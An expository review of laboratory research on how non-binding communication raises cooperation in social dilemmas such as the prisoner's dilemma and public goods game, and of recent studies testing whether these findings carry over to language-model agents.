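# What human experiments on communication in social dilemmas predict for AI agents

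## Social dilemmas, non-binding talk, and how much talk helps people

A social dilemma is a situation where each person earns more by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet everyone earns more if all cooperate than if nobody does. Pollution and the use of shared natural resources are the usual examples. Psychologists and economists have studied these dilemmas in the laboratory since the 1950s, mostly with small games played for money. One of their most consistent findings is that people cooperate far more when they can talk to each other, even though nothing they say is binding.

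The finding now also matters for language-model agents, which are large language models that choose actions and send messages by themselves under written instructions. Two such agents can face each other in a situation with the same structure. Whether talk would help them as it helps people depends on why it helps people.

### The games

In a social dilemma, each individual earns more by defecting regardless of what the others do, but everyone is better off when everybody cooperates. This is the standard definition, given by the psychologist Robyn Dawes in 1980, as restated in Agranov's survey chapter on experiments, *Communication in Games*. The smallest case is the prisoner's dilemma, which has two players and two choices. In the version that He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015) ran in Amsterdam for *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, two players who both cooperate earn 8 each, and two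 who both defect earn 4 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 12 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting therefore earns a player 12 instead of 8 against a cooperator, and 4 instead of 0 against a defector. Game theorists call such a choice dominant because it is the best one whatever the other player does.

The public goods game carries the same conflict over to groups. Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, used a typical set of numbers. Four players each receive 10 experimental dollars and divide them between a personal account and a common one. The experimenters then pay every player 0.4 times the total in the common account, whoever contributed. If $C_i$ is what player $i$ gives, that player earns

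$$(10 - C_i) + 0.4 \sum_j C_j$$

where the sum runs over all four players, $i$ included. If everyone gives everything, the common account holds 40 and each player earns 0.4 × 40 = 16. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 10. A lone free rider among three full contributors keeps 10 and collects 0.4 × 30 = 12 on top, which makes 22, while the three contributors get 12 each.

If the other three players give $T$ in total, player $i$'s payoff is $10 - 0.6\,C_i + 0.4\,T$. Player $i$ can't control $T$ and loses 60 cents on every dollar given, so giving nothing is dominant. But each dollar given returns 1.60 dollars to the group as a whole, so full contribution is best for the four players together.

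| The other three give, in total | Earnings from giving 0 | Earnings from giving 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 14 | 8 |
| 20 | 18 | 12 |
| 30 | 22 | 16 |

The gap is 6 in every row.

In a stag hunt, two hunters can go after a stag, which takes both of them, or each can catch a hare alone. The Amsterdam prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt if the payoff for defecting on a cooperator drops from 12 to 4. Defecting (the hare) then pays 4 for certain, and cooperating (the stag) pays 8 if the partner cooperates and nothing otherwise, so players are no longer tempted to exploit a cooperator. The game has two Nash equilibria, that is, combinations of choices from which no player gains by switching alone: both hunt the stag, or both hunt hares. The remaining obstacle to the better equilibrium is each player's doubt that the partner will cooperate.

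### Why standard theory gives talk no role in a dilemma

Economists call communication cheap talk when it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and leaves the payoffs unchanged. Experimenters take care to enforce these conditions. When Bochet and colleagues let groups talk face to face, the experimenters stayed within earshot and banned threats and offers of side payments, since side payments would have changed the game.

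Suppose two players care only about their own money and meet once. Talk doesn't change the payoffs, so it can only change what each player believes about the other. Let $p$ be the probability that the partner cooperates. In the Amsterdam game, cooperating earns $8p$ on average, and defecting earns $12p + 4(1-p)$, or $4 + 8p$. Defecting therefore earns 4 more on average, whatever the value of $p$, so even a conversation that raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9 doesn't change either player's best choice.

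The conversation should not change $p$ either. A player who plans to defect earns 12 if the partner cooperates and 4 if not, and so has a reason to promise cooperation. Making the promise does not change anyone's payoffs, so any player would make it, and a listener who understands this learns nothing from it. Agranov points out that every game with cheap talk has at least one "babbling" equilibrium, in which players ignore the messages and play as if nobody had spoken. In a one-shot dilemma, players who maximise money defect in every equilibrium, babbling or not.

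Repeating the game a known number of times does not restore cooperation. In a ten-round public goods game, round ten is a one-shot game, so nobody contributes there whatever anyone has said. Players can foresee this in round nine, so they know that contributing then can't earn them better treatment in round ten, and they contribute nothing in round nine either. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to the start. Bochet and colleagues describe such games as designed to unravel from the end.

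The argument makes the strong assumptions that players know which round is the last and are sure of each other's motives. If they do not know which round is the last, the unravelling cannot start, and cooperation can survive because each player fears losing it. Bochet and colleagues cite a 1982 model by David Kreps and co-authors in which even a small chance that some players reward cooperation for its own sake gives selfish players a reason to cooperate early, so that they pass for one of them. That can explain cooperation in the first rounds of a long game, but not in the last round or in a game that people play once.

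In the stag hunt, by contrast, cooperating earns $8p$ and defecting earns 4, so a player should cooperate when $p$ is above one half. A message that lifts $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes the best choice. The message is also somewhat credible, because a player who says "stag" and expects the partner to act on it does best by hunting the stag, while a player who intends to hunt hares earns 4 either way and gains nothing by lying. (Hare hunters would have a motive to mislead if the payoffs were changed so that they earned more when the partner hunted the stag.) Experiments mostly support the theory. In Agranov's survey, a single message from one player, restricted to naming an intended action, moved pairs strongly towards the better equilibrium when both stood to gain equally, but much less when only one stood to gain.

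Much of the later argument about talk depends on a link between the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The link is the conditional cooperator, a player who cooperates if he expects enough others to do so. When the money payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma, his preferences make the game a stag hunt, because he would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. Bochet and colleagues trace this idea to a 1967 paper by Amartya Sen. The prediction that talk has no effect therefore applies to players who maximise money and understand the game. If talk raises cooperation in one-shot dilemmas, either some players want something besides money or some don't understand the game.

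### How large the effect is

Talk raises cooperation substantially. In 1995, David Sally published the first large meta-analysis, which statistically pooled the results of 37 studies from 1958 to 1992. Citing Sally and a later review by Daniel Balliet, He et al. put the average gain in cooperation from meeting and talking at 40 percentage points.

That later review, *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010), pooled 45 effect sizes and found an overall effect of d = 1.01. The statistic d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individuals around their group's average. Researchers can use it to compare studies that count cooperative choices with studies that measure dollars contributed. If contributions follow a bell curve, a d of 1.01 means that the average person who could talk contributes more than about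 84 percent of the people who could not. For yes-or-no choices, a standard conversion gives a similar comparison. If 30 percent of people cooperate without talking, a d of 1.01 corresponds to roughly 73 percent cooperating when they can talk. The 30 percent is only an illustration, but the resulting gain is close to the 40 points that He and colleagues quote.

The average combines two quite different effects, 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages. By the same conversion, and from the same 30 percent baseline, face-to-face discussion would reach about 79 percent and written messages about 50 percent. Language-model agents mostly exchange text, so the written figure is the more natural starting point for them. Balliet also found a stronger effect in larger groups, and no statistically significant difference between talk before a repeated game and talk during it. With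 45 effect sizes to divide up, the analysis could have missed a moderate difference between talk before and during the game.

Fourteen years later, Balliet returned to the question with far more data. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analysed six decades of prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games in two ways. One analysis compared average cooperation across 2,340 samples with 229,528 participants in all. The other pooled 909 effects from comparisons within single studies, where researchers had changed one feature of the game. Communication and sanctions (punishment or reward) raised cooperation more than any other feature they examined.

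Comparisons within studies gave an effect of communication on cooperation of d = 0.464 (95 percent confidence interval 0.340 to 0.587), based on 191 effects from 76 studies. Jin and colleagues tested whether missing unfavourable results had inflated this figure and found no sign that they had. Comparisons across studies gave a smaller effect in the same direction. In the models without interaction terms, allowing communication was associated with a rise of about 0.53 in the log-odds of cooperation, which would raise a cooperation rate of 30 percent to about 42 percent. This estimate deserves less weight because experiments that allow talk also differ in other ways from those that do not, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences they had recorded.

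The newer average is less than half of Balliet's 1.01 and almost the same as his figure for written messages. The mix of channels is probably part of the reason, since the older studies had mostly measured conversation, and a pool with more typed and restricted messages will have a lower average. Consistent with this, the across-study analysis found that samples with two-way messages cooperated clearly more than samples with one-way messages. The one-way samples were statistically indistinguishable from samples with no communication, so letting someone make an announcement may do very little.

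The spread of effects around the new average is at least as informative as the average itself. A confidence interval shows how precisely researchers know the mean effect, while a prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, comparable experiment is likely to fall. For communication, the prediction interval runs from −0.692 to 1.620. If effects follow a bell curve within that range, talk would lower cooperation in roughly one new setting in five. So although communication increases cooperation on average, a particular conversation in a particular game may not help.

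Part of the spread comes from the payoffs. An index called K measures how sharply interests conflict. It is the gain from everyone cooperating rather than nobody, divided by the difference between the best and worst payoffs in the game, so a low K means a sharp conflict. K is (8 − 4)/(12 − 0), or one third, for the Amsterdam prisoner's dilemma, and the public goods game above gives the same value, (16 − 10)/(22 − 4). In the 79 effects for which Jin and colleagues could test the effect of K, talk helped more when K was low. Their estimated slope implies that the expected d falls by about 0.4 as K rises from 0.3 to 0.7. They also found that talk helped less in public goods games with a threshold than in ordinary ones, which fits this pattern because a player close to the threshold can have a selfish reason to contribute.

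This result is hard to explain from theory alone, which predicts that talk helps in games close to a stag hunt but not where the temptation to defect is strong. A simple explanation is that people already cooperate more without talking when the conflict is mild, which leaves less room for talk to help. The pattern is also not very robust. When Jin and colleagues kept only the samples in which participants played with real partners, the confidence interval for the corresponding across-study estimate included zero.

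In within-study comparisons, punishment raised cooperation slightly more than talk did, with an effect of d = 0.602, while the effect of reward was 0.459. These figures leave out the cost of getting people to cooperate. Punishment usually takes money from both the punisher and the person punished, whereas cheap talk is free by definition. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay and Rand, 2025) tested 360 variants of the public goods game with 7,100 participants. Punishment consistently raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43 percent improvement to a 44 percent loss. Of the 14 features the experiments varied, whether the group could communicate was the best predictor of where a game fell in that range.

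### What pooling studies leaves open

These numbers don't show why talk works, because a meta-analysis compares games with talk to games without it. In five minutes of free conversation around a table, people can explain the payoffs to each other, agree on a plan, make promises, size each other up, or start to like each other. The d would be the same whichever of these caused the effect.

Comparing subsets of studies only partly narrows down why talk helps. Agranov argues that if talk helped mainly by reducing uncertainty about what others will do, its effect should weaken as groups grow, because there are more people to be unsure about. Balliet found that the effect was stronger in larger groups. This is some evidence against a pure coordination account, but experiments with large groups also differ from two-player games in their payoffs and procedures, and Agranov regards the result as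 unexplained. The advantage of face-to-face talk is just as ambiguous. Seeing and hearing people could give their promises more weight, make strangers easier to read, or make the participants feel like a group.

The leading explanations for why talk helps people cooperate are coordination, promise-keeping, group identity and judging a partner's character. Since the 1970s, researchers have tried to separate them with experiments that allow one part of conversation and withhold another, but they have not reached agreement. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024) still describes the exact mechanisms as largely unclear.

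## When a result about people predicts what language-model agents will do

The four explanations for why talk helps people lead to different predictions about language-model agents. If talk helps because players can agree on a plan, an agent needs to do little more than read a message and act on it. If talk helps because people dislike breaking promises, an agent needs something that does the same job as that dislike. Getting from the human experiments to a prediction about agents therefore takes an argument with four premises:

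1. Talk raises cooperation in people through a mechanism M.
2. M works because people have a property P.
3. Language-model agents have P too.
4. Nothing in the agents' instructions or training overrides P.

If all four hold, talk should raise cooperation among agents. If any one fails, the human result is no longer evidence about agents, though agents that talk might still cooperate for some other reason.

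### What could be wrong with each premise

The first premise is stronger than the evidence from human experiments, which have not identified a single mechanism, and several may operate at once. If half of a 40-point gain came from promises and half from coordination (nobody knows the real split), agents that could coordinate but had no inclination to keep promises might show half of the human effect. They might show even less, because a plan helps little if nobody expects the others to stick to it.

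It is also hard to show which human property a mechanism depends on, because nearly all subjects share the candidates. An experimenter can hide the players' faces or restrict their messages to numbers, but can't recruit a control group that has never felt guilty. People may keep promises because they dislike disappointing a partner or because they want to keep their word, and an agent could have something like one motive without the other.

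Most of the dispute is about whether agents have the property at all. Language models learn by predicting human writing, which includes a great deal about promises, trust and betrayal. A model can therefore write a convincing promise and explain why breaking it would be wrong without being any more likely to keep it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) found a similar gap between models' answers and their actions. Its agents played a collective-risk dilemma, where players pay towards a common target and risk losing their remaining money if the group misses it. When the researchers asked separately whether contributing or keeping the money paid more, three of the models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5) were usually right, and their answers changed with the risk. But they contributed almost the same amount at low and high risk.

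Another worry is that the models have read about these experiments. Their training text includes game theory textbooks, which recommend defecting, and reports of human experiments, in which many people cooperate. A model that recognises the game could reproduce either. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) describes one way to check for this with classic psychological effects, which is to run the textbook version of a task and then a version with the same structure but invented content. If an effect shrinks in the invented version, it probably came partly from memory.

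Language-model agents can come close to people's average behaviour without behaving like individual people. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, repeated a large human experiment in which players on a network repeatedly played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Of nine models with downloadable weights, they picked the one whose average came closest to the human data, a version of Llama 4. On a regular grid it cooperated 29 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people, and its cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as people's had. But cooperation rates varied much less among agents than among people, with standard deviations of 7 and 17 percentage points, and the agents responded differently to what their neighbours had just done. Conditional cooperators are defined by how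 they respond to others, so a similar average is little evidence about whether agents are conditional cooperators.

The remaining factors are instructions and training. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further to be a useful assistant, which is called post-training. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) warns that post-training can push a model's choices away from those of people. A user's instructions can then push them further. In *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025) had models play ten rounds of a trust game, in which a sender decides how much money to pass to a receiver, the experimenters triple it, and the receiver returns some of it. The receiver was a simple program. When it returned half, each dollar sent came back as $1.50. OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini,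 instructed to maximise profit, still sent essentially nothing and earned 67 percent of what they could have. When instructed to be helpful, o3-mini earned 98 percent. The profit instruction had a quite different effect on DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model released within months of those two, which earned 90 percent because it tried sending money and adjusted to what came back.

Changes that should make no difference can matter just as much. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) described the same strategic, payoff-maximising character to their agents in either a paragraph or a bulleted list. When two GPT-5.2 agents played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, cooperation was 76 percentage points lower with the list than with the paragraph. The difference between formats was about as large for Claude Haiku 4.5,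 36 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 point for DeepSeek-V3.2. Cooperation that depends this much on formatting probably doesn't come from a stable disposition. An experiment on communication that uses one prompt and one model could easily report an effect of the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

### Where each mechanism acts

A little algebra shows what each mechanism would have to change. Take a one-shot prisoner's dilemma in which a player earns 37 by defecting on a cooperator, 30 if both cooperate, 17 if both defect and 0 by cooperating alone. Let $p$ be the chance, as the player sees it, that the partner cooperates. Let $k$ be the inner cost of defecting on a cooperator, in the same units as the payoffs. Cooperating is then worth $30p$ on average, and defecting is worth $(37-k)p + 17(1-p)$. Cooperating is better if

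$$30p > (37-k)p + 17(1-p), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{17}{10+k}.$$

With $k = 0$, $p$ would have to exceed 1.7, which is impossible, so the player defects whatever he believes, as standard theory predicts. With $k = 10$, the threshold is 17/20, or 0.85, so he cooperates only if he is nearly sure his partner will cooperate. With $k = 24$, it is 17/34, or 0.5. No belief can make cooperating worthwhile unless $k$ is above 7, the amount a player gains by exploiting a cooperator (37 − 30).

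Coordination raises $p$. A conversation that raises it from 0.4 to 0.6 changes the choice of a player with $k = 24$, but not of one with $k = 10$ or $k = 0$. So coordination alone can help in a one-shot dilemma only if the players already care about something besides points.

Promises raise the inner cost $k$. If a promise adds 24 to it, a player who started at zero will cooperate whenever he thinks his partner is more likely than not to cooperate. Exchanging promises may also raise $p$, since each player then has a reason to expect the other to keep his word.

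Type detection makes $p$ depend on the partner. Suppose players with $k = 24$ expect 40 percent of strangers to cooperate. Without talk they all defect, because 0.4 is below their threshold of 0.5. Now suppose that, after a conversation, they give 40 percent of partners a 0.7 probability of cooperating and the other 60 percent a 0.2 probability. The average is still 0.4, but they now cooperate with the first group, because 0.7 is above the threshold.

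Group identity has much the same effect as a higher $k$. Suppose a player values each of his partner's points at half a point of his own. If he defects on a cooperator, the partner gets 0 instead of 30, which he counts as a loss of 15. He also minds less when he cooperates and his partner defects, because the partner's 37 points are worth 18.5 to him. Together, these effects put his threshold at 7/15, or about 0.47.

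The model also shows why payoff size should matter. If all payoffs are multiplied by ten and $k$ stays at 24, the threshold becomes 170/124, which is above 1, so the player never cooperates. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Cooperation changed with the scale, but in different directions for different language models, and the size of the change also depended on the language of the prompt. A fixed inner cost is therefore unlikely to explain how all of these language models behave.

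The inequality assumes that a player's own choice is no evidence about the partner's, which is a much safer assumption for people than for language models. Two copies of the same model may well choose alike, and an agent that is sure of this compares 30 for cooperating with 17 for defecting. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their partner was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six of the nine always defected at 0 percent and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the joint one, so expecting a similar partner to choose alike can lead to cooperation even with $k = 0$. We can't learn much about this from human experiments, because people don't have copies of themselves to play against.

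### What agents do without talk

A first way to check whether agents have an inner cost like people's is to see whether they cooperate without talking. If a model understands a one-shot dilemma and deliberately cooperates, it acts as if its $k$ is greater than the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Defection is harder to interpret, because even a player with $k = 24$ defects if he expects his partner to defect.

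Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, provide the most systematic test. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the smaller Qwen3-30B, and GPT-4o from May 2024 as an older comparison. Each model played with every other in four games:

- a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0;
- a public goods game with three players, where each player gets back half of whatever he contributes;
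- a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other, at the same moment, whether to share the returns;
- the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers differ, both receive the lower one, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other, so each wants to undercut the other slightly.

The prompt listed the payoffs, labeled the actions A0, A1 and so on, and included the objective "maximize your total points". The agent answered with a probability for each action.

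In one-shot play the newer models almost always defected, in most cases 100 percent of the time. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it gave nothing in about 80 percent of cases. In some of its answers GPT-4o identified the dominant action and then randomised anyway, to "stay unpredictable", so its cooperation doesn't show that it is a conditional cooperator. Kundu and colleagues found the same split with a partly different set of models. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with no mention of similarity, eight of nine defected essentially every time, and GPT-4o was again the exception.

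The written reasoning suggests that the newer models defected because of a low $k$, not a low $p$. In one example, Gemini 3 Flash identified the game as a "classic Prisoner's Dilemma" despite the neutral labels, which supports the worry about what models have read. It then wrote out its expected points and showed that any probability of cooperating would lower them, whatever the partner did. A player who was merely pessimistic about the partner wouldn't argue this way. Only a few responses, all from Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning, gave trust or the common good as a reason to cooperate.

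But telling a model to maximise its own points amounts to telling it to set $k$ to zero. Tewolde and colleagues' results could mean that the models have no inner cost, or that they have one and the instruction overrides it, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. It does show what to expect from agents whose users tell them to get the best result for themselves, as users probably often do in commerce and negotiation.

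Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules of the games to see what would restore cooperation. They measured how much of the possible gain the players captured, from 0 percent if everybody defects to 100 percent if everybody cooperates. They also simulated selection, in which models that earned more became more common in the population.

| Added to the game | Share of the possible gain | After simulated selection |
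|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation: new partners, each with a visible record | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with the records of past partners as well | 23% | not measured |
| A mediator who can play for both | 70% | 100% |
| A binding contract on payments | 80% | 100% |

Each of these can make cooperation the better choice for a player with $k = 0$. In the repeated game, another round followed with a probability of 80 percent. If both players respond to any defection by never cooperating again, a player in the prisoner's dilemma can expect 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 points from mutual cooperation. Defecting in the first round earns 3 points then and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 7. A contract can work even in a single round. If each defector must give the other player 2 points, cooperating earns 2 and defecting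 earns 1, whatever the other player does. The mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over their decision. If only one does, the mediator can protect that player by defecting on their behalf.

Reputation did surprisingly badly. When a partner had just defected, the models defected in 80 to 100 percent of cases, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. This isn't promising for type detection, which requires agents to treat a partner better once they have evidence that the partner cooperates.

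The researchers did not test cheap talk. An appendix lists it among the "non-examples", arrangements that can't resolve a social dilemma because defecting remains dominant. That is correct for players with $k = 0$, but standard theory predicts the same for people, and that prediction is wrong. Whether talk helps language-model agents therefore still has to be tested. The results suggest testing it in the stag hunt, which the models also played and where GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 regularly failed to reach the better equilibrium. In that game, a message that raises $p$ could help even an agent that cares only about its own points.

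### Reasoning models, other prompts and older models

An earlier, widely cited explanation is that models defect because they were trained to reason at length before they answer. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round and could choose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group that allowed neither. The agents couldn't talk, and the prompt gave them no goal.

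Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, and GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 contributed between 13.7 and 14.9. None of these four ever free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. Among OpenAI's reasoning models, o1-mini averaged 5.4 tokens and free-rode in 69 percent of its decisions, and o1-preview averaged 9.2 and free-rode in 51 percent. Agents cited the Nash equilibrium and the advantages of free-riding more often in groups where cooperation collapsed.

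The link with reasoning is less clear within o3-mini, which the researchers ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Average contributions rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens, but free-riding was also most common at the highest level, at 30 percent. The results for that level and for o1-preview each come from a single run. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so the study can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of other features of the company's training.

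CoopEval weakens the explanation further, because Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B defected whether reasoning was on or off. Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because developers now train all their models on text from reasoning models. The difference in prompts may matter too, since CoopEval's prompts stated a goal that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues left out of theirs.

In other experiments, some recent models cooperated at high rates. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models and found a 48-fold difference between the least and the most cooperative. Four leading Anthropic models cooperated 69 to 71.5 percent of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models 1.5 to 6.3 percent. The company that trained a model predicted its cooperation better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.5,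 also from Anthropic, defected in CoopEval, so the high rates can't be a fixed trait of the company's models. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), three open models without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout, cooperated nearly 100 percent of the time in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 percent of the time when it saw one past round and 25 percent when it saw 80.

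Instructions probably account for part of the disagreement. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, most models contributed even when missing the target carried no risk, so every contribution was a pure loss. Most of them behaved differently in this case depending on whether the prompt clearly stated the goal. At risks above zero, rewording the prompt made little difference. An agent's cooperation without talk therefore seems to depend on the model, the game and the stated goal together. An experiment on talk needs its own control group that gets the same prompt but can't communicate.

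The models of 2023 and 2024 had looked more cooperative. Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025), in *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, played trust games with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. All three sent and returned money without being told to be generous, and telling them to be selfish or unselfish changed their choices more than switching models did. In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, according to the review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated at least as much as a typical person. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show that when one generation of models looks like cooperative people, the next may not.

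### How the agents compare with people

People who can't talk to each other still cooperate to some extent. In public goods games, they typically start by contributing about half of their endowment and then give less from round to round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites meta-analyses that found an average contribution of 37.7 percent of the endowment, and a cooperation rate of about 37 percent in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas. If the people who cooperate understand the game, more than a third of players must have a $k$ above the gain from exploiting a cooperator. Talk can then lead these players to cooperate just by changing what they expect others to do.

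The agents' cooperation rates are mostly well above or below the human figure. They are near zero when the agents are told to maximise points in a one-shot game, and 70 or even 100 percent in some other set-ups. Even when agents come close to the human figure, their behaviour may follow a different pattern. At low and medium reasoning effort, o3-mini contributed around 10 of its 20 tokens round after round. People start at about that level but usually cut back when others free-ride.

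Such baselines limit what an experiment with talk can show. If a model always cooperates in silence, conversation can't increase its cooperation, however well it keeps promises. Conversation could increase cooperation in a model that always defects, but if the model defects because it maximizes only its own points, agreeing on a plan won't be enough in a one-shot dilemma. The conversation would also have to give it a reason to stick to the plan.

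## Face-to-face talk, chat and numerical messages

Researchers have compared ways of communicating before a public goods game to find out which parts of a conversation people need in order to cooperate. People who meet around a table can see who is in their group, watch faces, hear voices and say whatever they like. In an anonymous chat room, they can still write whatever they like, but they can't see or hear each other. In the most restricted version, they can only send a number. The most important question for language-model agents is how much of communication's effect on cooperation remains without faces and voices.

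| Channel | Players can identify each other | Face | Voice | Own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face-to-face talk | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Video conference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Seeing each other in silence | yes | yes | no | no |
| Audio conference | no | no | yes | yes |
| Facebook group | yes | photos | no | yes |
| Anonymous chat | no | no | no | yes |
| Numerical messages | no | no | no | no |

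### Early experiments with face-to-face talk

In 1977 Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee published an experiment with groups of typically eight people. Each person could take $2.50, or take $12 and impose a $1.50 fine on everyone in the group, including themselves. Taking the $12 earned a person $8 more than taking the $2.50, whatever the others did, but if all eight took it, the fines cancelled it out and nobody earned anything. Some groups could discuss the dilemma before choosing, and others could talk only about an unrelated topic. Discussing the dilemma raised cooperation a lot, while talking about something else made little difference.

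Later work mostly agrees. In a trust game, Bicchieri and Lev-On (2011) found that irrelevant talk had much less effect than talk about the game, both face to face and online. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2020), in *Communication, Expectations and Trust*, cite that result, but in their own trust game, friendly talk unrelated to the game was also associated with more trust. So small talk may have some effect, but a much smaller one than discussing what to do.

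In 1988, the economists Mark Isaac and James Walker let groups talk before a public goods game. Contributions rose considerably, and groups often gave everything they had. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) used a game about a common-pool resource, such as a fishery, in which the group does best when its members use a moderate amount. They let groups talk face to face and also gave some of them a way to punish. The groups with both came closest to the best possible result. The players didn't know which round would be the last, so the argument that cooperation unravels backward from the last round doesn't apply.

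A face-to-face meeting includes everything in the first row of the table, so none of these experiments could show which part people needed in order to cooperate.

### Four channels in one experiment

Bochet and colleagues compared face-to-face talk, an anonymous chat room, numerical messages and silence. They ran each one with and without punishment, which made eight treatments. Undergraduates at Brown University played the public goods game from the first section for ten rounds, in fixed groups. The channels worked as follows:

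- Face-to-face groups talked once, for five minutes, before the first round.
- Chat groups typed to each other before rounds 1, 4 and 7. They knew each other only by letters, and an experimenter checked every message so that nobody could reveal who they were.
- In the numerical treatment, each player typed a "possible" contribution before every round and could revise it as the others' numbers appeared, at first for up to 90 seconds.

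After each round, players saw what each member of their group had given. The computer reshuffled the letters identifying players every round, so even people who had met face to face couldn't track a particular person. In the punishment treatments, a player could then pay 25 cents to take a dollar from someone else.

The original paper of 2002 contained an error in the data from one chat session. These are the averages per player and round from the corrected version:

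| Channel | Contribution, no punishment | Contribution, with punishment | Earnings, no punishment | Earnings, with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 6.93 | 12.85 | 12.52 |
| Numbers | 4.68 | 6.72 | 12.89 | 12.48 |
| Chat | 8.14 | 9.59 | 14.88 | 14.93 |
| Face-to-face | 9.62 | 9.77 | 15.77 | 15.74 |

Five minutes of face-to-face talk doubled contributions. Every player in those groups gave all 10 dollars in each of the first four rounds. In the last round, when nobody could gain anything by keeping the others happy, 25 of the 32 players still gave everything. By then, contributions in the silent groups had fallen to 1.94 dollars.

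Chat produced about 70 percent of the gain from meeting in person. The difference between the two is only weakly significant (p = 0.065), and it isn't significant at any usual level if one chat group that cooperated badly is left out. So people can get most of the benefit of talking in person without seeing or hearing each other or knowing who they are talking to.

The chat groups met three times and the face-to-face groups only once, so the comparison isn't quite clean. More meetings should help cooperation, but they may also have tempted people to cheat. Contributions in the chat groups fell to 7.75 in round 3 and 6.92 in round 6, just before the second and third chats, and recovered to 9.42 and 9.00 just after them. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players free-rode before a chat because they could use it to repair the damage. One player cut their contribution from 10 to 0 in the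 round before a chat, then begged the others to believe it had been a typing error.

About a third of the chat messages had nothing to do with the game. In about a quarter of the rest, players worked out the best strategy ("If we all keep putting in $10, we'll all earn $25"). Most of the others were commitments to that strategy, such as "I'm with you, A", or encouragement.

Punishment without talk raised contributions by about 2 dollars but didn't raise earnings. At an average contribution of 6.93, players would have earned 10 + 0.6 × 6.93 = 14.16 per round if punishing had cost nothing. They earned 12.52, so punishment cost an average of 1.64 per player per round, slightly more than the extra contributions had brought in. In 22 percent of cases, players punished someone who had given more than the group's average, and the highest contributors tended to give less in the round after they were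 punished.

Punishment added almost nothing to contributions in the face-to-face groups, but it raised contributions in the chat groups to 9.59, practically the face-to-face level. In *The Effect of Virtual Communication Channels on Human Behavior*, a review of 21 experiments, Walther (2025) notes that face-to-face talk beat chat here only where people could free-ride without risking punishment. A threat of punishment would hardly have closed the gap if chat had left people confused about the game. People in the chat groups probably lacked assurance that the others would do as they said.

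### What faces and voices add

An earlier experiment with e-mail supports this reading. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1998) let groups of five communicate either face to face or by e-mail, and the e-mail groups contributed 24 percent less, compared with a shortfall of only 15 percent for chat in Bochet and colleagues' experiment. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer removed the conflict between a player's own interest and the group's, groups did equally well with either channel, so e-mail was good enough for explaining the game and fell short only when people had a reason to cheat.

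E-mail may also do worse than chat because people open e-mails one at a time, perhaps in different orders, and have no running record of who has agreed to what. In a chat room, everyone sees the same messages in the same order.

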